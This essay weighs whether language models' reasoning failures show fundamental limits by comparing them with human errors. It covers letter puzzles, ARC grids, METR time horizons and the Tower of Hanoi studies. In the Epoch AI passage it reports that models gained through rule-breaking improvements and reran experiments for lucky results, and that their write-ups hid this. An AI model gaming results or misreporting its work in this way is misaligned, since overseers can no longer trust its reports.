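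The best-known case is the dispute over letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Hongjing Lu and Keith Holyoak reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. It also did well on digit matrices, grids of numbers with one entry missing. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without any training on such problems.

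*Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Hodel and West, 2023) challenged the claim that GPT-3 matches people at analogical reasoning. It used letter puzzles based on an invented alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. In that alphabet n follows t, so replacing the last letter of b f z t with the next one gives b f z n. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of the puzzles.

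Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger test with 263 people and three OpenAI models. They rearranged between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the solver the new order. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols.

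They also changed the digit matrices. One version put the missing entry in a random position instead of the bottom right corner, and another replaced the digits with symbols.

| Problems | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter puzzles, all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, missing entry moved | 77% | 48% | 48% |
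| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

The skeptics' clearest evidence comes from the matrices in which the missing entry was moved. GPT-4 scored 9 points higher than people on the original matrices but 29 points lower on these, although the grids used the same kinds of patterns. It apparently understood the format, since it correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Using symbols had little effect on either GPT-4's or people's scores, so unfamiliar characters don't explain the drop.

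The harder letter puzzles are less useful to skeptics. When a puzzle had one extra complication, such as a reversed string, people got 36 percent right and GPT-4 got 27 percent. With three, people got only 26 percent right. As with the abstract card task, a model's failure on these puzzles is weak evidence about its ability.

### Whether counting was the obstacle

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to an earlier version of this study, which covered only the letter puzzles. They attributed the low scores to the need to count letter positions, not to an inability to reason by analogy.

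In one test, GPT-4 had a tool that runs programs, and it wrote its own code to look up the positions of the letters without being told to. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 when they moved by two, about as well as the roughly 100 people who took each version. Without the tool, GPT-4 did significantly worse. The results were nearly the same with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 had not simply memorized published answers.

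GPT-4's remaining errors also looked fairly human. In some puzzles, a d c b e changes to a b c d e, and the intended rule is to sort the letters. Swapping the second and fourth letters produces the same change but gives a different answer on the next string. Webb and colleagues counted 46 percent of GPT-4's errors as following a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39 percent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study. Like some of Luria's peasants, a solver who reads the question differently may still be reasoning well.

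Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the puzzles require counting. To solve the example from the invented alphabet, one only has to see that n comes after t, and it doesn't matter that t is the ninth letter. They had also tested the models on this skill. Given a scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and almost always named the previous one correctly.

This is a strong objection, but naming the next letter is easier than finding a rule and applying it to a new string. GPT-4 may have been able to do each step separately but not combine them in a single answer. Its errors with the code tool support part of the counting explanation. GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when they extended a sequence by skipping a letter, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap.

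However, the two tests of GPT-4 differed in written reasoning as well as in access to the tool. The prompt without the tool told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length when it had the tool. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning, and a third test with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for bare answers on the digit matrices, so the lack of written reasoning might also explain the result for the moved entry. Counting is a much less likely explanation for that result.

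Lewis and Mitchell were right that these models' reasoning was fragile in ways that people's was not. But Webb and colleagues correctly argued that this didn't mean the ability was missing, since the same network could solve many of the puzzles under better conditions. Neither group tested a reasoning model, so their results don't show how much of the weakness remains in those models.

### People and reasoning models on grid puzzles

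*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026) compares people with more recent models on the ARC puzzles used for H-ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The researchers wanted to know what rule a solver might have followed to reach a wrong answer.

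Researchers started with a program that solves a puzzle correctly and had a language model suggest small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or model had given. After excluding answers that looked like slips or unfinished work, they reproduced about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of the model errors, depending on the model setting.

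In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer came from a program that turns the rightmost shape red, a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

Both tendencies were widespread. Programs that reproduced human errors on the main set of puzzles were 19 percent shorter than the correct programs. The editing method tends to shorten programs, but only by 5 percent when LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers. Programs that reproduced the models' errors were also shorter than those in this comparison group. About 21 percent of the human errors they could reproduce fit some of the examples but not all. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, the figure was 40 percent.

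A program that produces the same answer as a person may not describe what the person was thinking. The method also searches only for rules close to the correct one, so it misses errors that come from a completely different idea. Even so, the results are evidence against treating an oversimplified rule as proof that a system cannot reason abstractly, because people who can reason abstractly make the same kind of mistake.

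The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was also more accurate than people, solving 80.6 percent of the puzzles on a single attempt compared with an estimated 59.9 percent. The puzzles are public, so it may have seen some in training, and its score may overstate how well it handles new ones. The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 25 percent at its lowest reasoning effort, 51 percent at medium and 72 percent at high. The network was the same each time, so most of its failures at low effort did not reflect a limit on what it could do.

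### Similar errors on different puzzles

Different puzzles were hard for people and for models. LeGris and colleagues compared how often people solved each puzzle with each model's success rate. The correlations were between 0.30 and 0.34, where 1 would mean that the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for people and the model. Correlations among the models were higher, between 0.49 and 0.82.

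These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The comparison among models includes three effort settings of GPT-OSS-120B, which should agree because they use the same network. Chance variation in success rates also lowers every correlation. A correlation near 0.3 is still low for people and models that make the same general kinds of mistake.

The kinds of error in this study are poor evidence that models lack abstract reasoning, because people who can reason abstractly make them too. But the human failure rate on a particular puzzle is a poor estimate of how often a capable model would fail it. Similarly, two students can both know algebra and still tend to drop minus signs. They may lose marks on different questions, so one student's score on question 7 is a poor guide to how hard the other will find it.

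A high human error rate on a puzzle does not by itself excuse a model's failure, since the puzzle may be easy for models in general. If a model fails a puzzle that nearly everyone solves, the difference is real, but the model may still solve other puzzles that need the same ability. Averages over many puzzles of one type are safer evidence than any single puzzle, provided that nobody chose the puzzles for being especially hard for either people or models.

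### Sutskever on how little data people need

Some people who built these models also say they generalize badly. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He has an interest in the view that scale alone is not enough, because he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose strategy depends on new research ideas.

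Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming to explain how a model can excel on tests and still make basic errors. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

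Sutskever's main argument is that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a model trains on and knows less, but understands what they know more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. He is too generous to people on this last point, since more than a quarter of those who answered the car wash question got it wrong. But the difference in data is enormous, even if Buckner is right that people get more examples than critics count.

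Sutskever considers the reply that evolution supplied the missing data. He accepts this for vision and movement, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But he thinks it cannot explain why people learn mathematics and programming well, because those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning.

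The video game experiment complicates that conclusion. Video games are recent too, yet players needed about 11 times as long when they could no longer use what they knew about objects and surfaces. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months. So people may learn a new skill quickly because it draws on very old knowledge, and the same could be true of mathematics.

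Another result from the same study supports Sutskever. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A program that learned by trial and error needed about 4 million with either set, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with the unfamiliar pictures. People still knew how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals, which probably explains part of the difference. The program was a 2017 design that started with no prior knowledge, so the ratio does not apply to current language models.

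### Whether inefficient learning implies a ceiling

A simple formula shows how a learner that needs far more data can still reach the same level. Suppose that the error rate falls as training examples accumulate:

error rate = floor + *c* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *c* measures how inefficient the learner is, and the floor is the error that no amount of data removes. If one learner's *c* is ten times another's, it needs 100 times as many examples to get equally close to its floor. Only the floor limits ability in the skeptics' sense, and it can't be determined by measuring *c*. Real learning curves are less regular, but the distinction between *c* and the floor still holds.

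Sutskever doesn't claim a ceiling for deep learning either. He takes human learning as proof that "it can be done" by a machine, though he allows that this might be harder if neurons do more computing than scientists think. When Patel said one proposed improvement might be hard to train, Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning." His doubts are about the current recipe. He does not expect a hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything, a view close to the most modest claim about fundamental limits.

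Inefficient learning can still limit models in practice when examples run out. Sutskever points out that the supply of training text is finite. In games and mathematics, developers can give a system as much practice as it needs and check the results automatically, as with AlphaGo's games against itself. Nobody can do the same for a newly discovered disease with 12 known patients. If models learn inefficiently but have no fixed limit on what they can learn, they should do best where practice is plentiful and results are easy to check, and worst where examples are few and feedback is slow.

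### New results in mathematics and AI research

Recent evidence on novelty roughly fits this prediction. During 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, some decades old. Nobody had written solutions that the systems could copy, so these results refute the claim that models can only repeat answers from their training data.

An earlier sign of this came in August 2025, when Sébastien Bubeck tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce the main theorem of a paper too recent to be in its training data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the result as an independent rediscovery.

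Many human proofs combine known techniques, so if AI proofs are unoriginal for doing the same, most mathematicians' work is unoriginal too. A better objection is that developers publicize successes and rarely report how many attempts failed. Those failures matter for judging how reliable the systems are, but a single proof is enough to show that a system of this kind can produce one.

Mathematics is also unusually favorable to models, since a computer can check a proof. Research on AI itself is a harder test in this respect, because ideas have to be tested in expensive experiments with noisy results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye reported how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with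 a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its method slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the rules, the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results, and their write-ups disclosed little or nothing about this.

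Another part of the test suggests that models can fail at research because they cannot make an idea work, even when they do not have to come up with it themselves. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, yet both fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

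Other evidence suggests the opposite, that AI is stronger in execution than in ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made a piece of software for graphics chips run over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better." By contrast, people came up with Muon, a new training technique that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 percent. Models may execute well when a computer can measure each improvement within seconds, but badly when they have to interpret a few slow experiments.

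That would also explain two other results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a loosely worded request to post-train Luna, but it could rely on established methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results.

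Epoch AI's test covers one invention, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. The test also has no ordinary human baseline. It compares models with a method that had already succeeded, and researchers publish few of their failed ideas. To measure how often capable people fail at this task, Epoch AI would have to give a group of researchers the same starting code and the same 3,000 hours of computing, and count how many match the published result.

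## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

Inventing a training method, as Epoch AI asked two models to do, takes a long chain of decisions, and an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this worry into a general argument against language models in lectures in 2023. A model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that nothing ever brings it back. The probability of getting through *n* steps is then:

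P(success) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 is almost zero. LeCun concluded that this accumulation of errors could not be fixed without a major redesign. The designs he prefers are also neural networks, so he was criticizing one way of producing answers, not deep learning as a whole.

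### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a bookkeeper as much as to a language model. It assumes that any single error makes the whole task fail, and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another.

If the solver notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90 percent.

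| Errors per step | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The solver has a 50% chance of success when the task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the rate of lasting errors. Cutting that rate tenfold lets the solver work ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the formula alone does not imply a fixed limit on task length. A skeptic who claims there is one has to show that something stops the rate from falling.

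It also matters whether errors are independent. If a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2 percent of the steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1 percent. But it completes 57 percent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent, and half of its 1,000-step tasks instead of almost none. Dependence can also make things worse, if one error makes the next more likely.

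### How often people slip, and how often they notice

Engineers have estimated human error rates per action for use in safety calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study assumed that an operator would misread a label and choose the wrong switch about 3 times in 1,000. For simple arithmetic that a person checks without redoing it on paper, it assumed about 3 errors in 100. These figures relied heavily on expert judgment. At a constant 3 percent error rate, a person would have about even odds of completing 23 sums without an uncorrected mistake.

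Human error rates also change during a task. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. The formula's single value of *e* is therefore wrong for people doing monotonous work.

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason summarized studies in which people detected roughly 70 to 86 percent of their own errors. They caught slips in routine actions most often and mistakes in solving unfamiliar problems least often. If someone errs on 1 percent of steps and repairs 80 percent of the errors, the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected error is 82 percent, compared with 37 percent if no errors are repaired. Even 82 percent is poor for a payroll or a bridge, which is why organizations add checklists and second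 readers.

These tasks show that even capable people could not complete long tasks if they could never correct their errors. But none of them is similar enough to what language models do to provide a baseline for a particular model failure.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most discussed evidence that models break down over many steps came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

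- In the Tower of Hanoi, no disc may go on top of a smaller one, and moving a stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides without moving backward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

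The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

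Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. By Marcus's reading of the charts, it got less than 80 percent right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight. Compounding errors explain only part of this decline. If its success rate with five discs was 95 percent, a constant error rate per move would give 81 percent with seven discs, which is close to the actual result, and 66 percent with eight, which is far above it.

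Other results fit the formula even less well. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, usually going wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. If so, this failure was partly due to unfamiliar material rather than accumulated slips.

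Random token sampling was not the main cause of the failures either. With sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles and first failed completely at nine discs. When the researchers removed the randomness, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles.

The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before even when the prompt contained the solution method and they only had to carry it out. This was the most damaging result for them, and it held for both Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi.

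### Output limits and puzzles with no solution

Claude Opus wrote most of *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), according to its human co-author. The comment objected that the tests could not "distinguish reasoning from typing," since a model that knows the method may still be unable to list thousands of moves within its output limit. It also pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

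The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models had been marked down for failing to solve it. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs. Their main finding for River Crossing still held, because most models had already failed with three pairs.

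The objection about output length applies only to the largest towers. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer. At roughly ten tokens a move, two copies of the twelve-disc solution would exceed the limit. But two copies of the eight-disc solution would need only about 5,000 tokens, and the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. A model might still shorten its work when the full answer would be long, which would fit the drop in reasoning, but it did not reach the token limit on the eight-disc puzzle.

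The comment also proposed accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program that prints the moves. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow tools. They compared the models to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software can do them, and argued that the teacher wants to test understanding. A ban on tools is reasonable when testing careful execution, but less reasonable when testing whether a model understands the puzzle, since a student who can write a correct general program for the Tower of Hanoi understands it rather well.

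### Marcus on the people who fail eight discs

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Marcus called the study devastating but acknowledged as a weakness that many people, though not all, also make mistakes on the eight-disc version. He answered that people invented computers to solve large, tedious problems reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

Marcus's concession makes the study much weaker evidence that the models can't reason, because people who fail at eight discs can still reason. His answer, like his earlier remark about arithmetic, is about what people should want from a machine, not what the method can achieve. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, had a better reply. He told Marcus that the argument rested on the models' written reasoning, which he did not consider logical, and on their failure to follow a procedure they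 had been given, not on a claim that people have no limits.

Marcus also argued that people fail for lack of memory, and that a model with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. But these are different kinds of memory. A network's parameters store what it learned in training, and they do little to help it track where disc 3 is after move 140. The model has to work that out from the moves it has already written, while a person with a physical Tower of Hanoi can look at the discs.

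Many people would plausibly fail under the models' conditions too, but how many is unclear. Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores for their puzzles, and Marcus gives no figure. Psychologists have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, but usually with three to five discs and with the pegs in view. A matching test would give people the rules and the method, take away the tower, and ask them to write out all 255 moves. They would need pen and paper, since the models could write freely, and some reason not to give up.

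### How METR measures long tasks

Puzzles like these are long but repetitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their length by how long they take people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has four steps:

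1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. A model attempts each task in six separate runs, using tools such as a programming environment.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

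A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. METR wants long tasks in which later work depends on earlier work, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. It does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately.

The people in the comparison group average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without background on it, like a new hire, and METR asks them to work quickly. An employee who already knew the project would probably need less time.

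This human comparison sets the length of a task, but it is easily mistaken for a human success rate. The average includes only successful attempts, although people failed often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points to METR's chart, where people succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks. By the 50 percent success standard used for models, the human horizon was therefore about 90 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

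### Half-lives and the human curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that LeCun's kind of arithmetic fit METR's results. If a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so a model with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

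The same rule predicts how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that the 80 percent horizons of models in general are a quarter to a sixth of their 50 percent horizons, so the prediction of a third fits only roughly.

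People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. From their 50 percent success at an hour and a half, Ord calculated that a constant rate would leave 6.25 percent at 12 hours, while people were still above 20 percent. The correct figure is 0.4 percent, because 12 hours is three doublings and each doubling squares the success rate, so the difference was larger than he reported. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would be an important weakness of current AI. But he also warned that the chart combined people of different abilities, and a mixture of strong and weak solvers produces a curve that falls slowly even if nobody corrects anything.

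Later work moved away from constant rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts how an analyst named Hamilton fitted curves of this form:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the scale, and κ (kappa) sets how fast success falls. A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a slower fall on long tasks. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to solvers who all succeed half the time on tasks that take an hour and a half.

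| Solver | κ | Success at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 0.4% |
| Best models | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1% to 9% |
| People | 0.37 | 22% |

After these results, Ord wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates decline as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish that people, and to a lesser degree models, become less likely to fail as a task goes on, or that people correct more of their errors. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate, the long tasks that a solver completes will mostly be easy ones. The overall curve then flattens even though the solver never improves. Zhao proves that curves like these are consistent with failure rates that stay constant, fall or even rise within a task.

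Repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases across METR's data, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Random slips would produce mixed results far more often. Many failures seem to come from something about the task that makes the model fail each time, which the compounding formula leaves out.

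Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when more steps follow it. In four experiments, two openly available reasoning models solved the same problems at two lengths, and each time they were less accurate on the opening steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, but Claude failed earlier with twelve discs than with ten, which looks similar. In such cases *e* grows with *n*, and success falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. The slower human decline in the data is real, but it has no agreed cause, because no one has yet tested whether people show the same effect on the same problems.

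### From one hour to 27

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth then accelerated. If the error rate had been constant, horizons would have stayed where they were. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, recorded one jump in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

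By then the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even its enlarged test set had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

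The upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler calculates that if human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is too small to account for a rise from one hour to 27 hours, and doubling times change by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Difficulty also doesn't increase evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

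The models still write one token after another, yet the length of the tasks they can complete has grown more than twentyfold in 20 months, which is strong evidence against reading LeCun's formula as a ceiling. Either they make fewer errors per step or they repair more of them, and probably both. In its original paper, METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much more often, while the early one tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

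The trend doesn't refute every skeptic. Training methods changed along with the size of the models, so the trend cannot show that scale alone was enough. METR's agents also run code and read the results, which Marcus could count as a step toward his hybrid. But then developers could overcome the limit by connecting a model to a computer.

### Very long and hard-to-check work

A horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half working days. Nobody has timed many people on tasks that take months, and METR would need many such tasks to measure a model's success rate. Extending the trend to them assumes that no new problems appear on longer tasks, and Zhao's experiments give some reason to doubt that. For both people and models, a rate of lasting errors that is harmless over a week can still ruin a year's work.

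A solver can correct only the errors it notices, and errors are harder to notice when results are hard to check. If models can complete long tasks partly because they correct their errors, they should do worse where feedback is slow or missing. Epoch AI's test fits this prediction, and METR's original paper also found that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback.

The November update included a few tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks of this kind too. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had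 been clearly below it a year before.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI to argue that the benchmark transfers poorly to ordinary work. Faisal reports from Naam's analysis that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

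That is a serious warning for anyone who expects a model with a 27-hour horizon to do 27 hours of a colleague's work, but it is weaker evidence of a limit. Employees know their company's code, customers and unwritten habits, and a model may fail because nobody told it about them. A skilled contractor on the first day would fail some of the same tasks for that reason. OpenAI or Google could find out how many by giving a sample of the tasks to newly hired engineers, with the same instructions and files that the model received. METR could run a similar test on its evaluation designs by mixing in proposals from human researchers and hiding who wrote each one. Faisal gives no acceptance rate for human proposals, and researchers reject many of one another's ideas.

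## Differences between human and model errors, and when they matter

A human baseline shows how often people fail a task, but not whether they fail on the same questions as a model. Suppose METR rejected half of the evaluation designs that human researchers proposed and half of those that models proposed. The rates would match even if the people's designs were mostly too expensive and the models' mostly measured the wrong thing. A manager deciding whether to use the models needs to know what they get wrong now. A skeptic judging whether AI limitations are fundamental also needs to know why the models make those errors and whether they will keep making them.

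### Measuring whether mistakes coincide

Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most questions by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers count as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If each is right 90 percent of the time, by chance alone both would be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. For two solvers with these accuracies, κ also determines how often both are wrong.

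| κ | Agreement | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

In one experiment, ten people and several image networks named the objects in 1,280 altered pictures, where a cat might have the texture of an elephant's skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

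A high κ would not have proved that the strategies were the same, because different methods can fail on the same questions. A low κ doesn't prove that they differed either, because if errors are random slips, two people using the same method will slip on different questions and their κ will be near zero. The networks' κ of 0.068 should therefore be compared with the 0.331 between people, not with a perfect score of 1.

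Newer results are often higher, although they come from different pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. In picture tests by Kang and colleagues, the best models' agreement with the majority human answer reached about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the majority of the others. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of a shared mechanism. They also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed between 9 and 60 percent of the models' answers but did not bring them closer to the answers people gave in those conditions.

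People also differ from one another in the errors they make. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ averaged 0.489 across pairs drawn from ten observers but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study and confirmed that people agreed more with each other than with models. But the margins of error were too wide to rank the models, so claims that one model errs more like a person than another need a lot of data.

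### Humanity's First Exam

For language models, the most detailed recent comparison comes from Humanity's First Exam, a collection of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues. They started with model mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions that tested the same skills. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure by a leading model would look absurd. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

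The researchers then wrote four variants of each question and again kept only those that some model had failed. Four people answered each original question without calculators or web searches. If fewer than three answered correctly, the researchers dropped the whole family. They removed more families for problems such as ambiguity, which left 136 of the 315, each trimmed to four questions.

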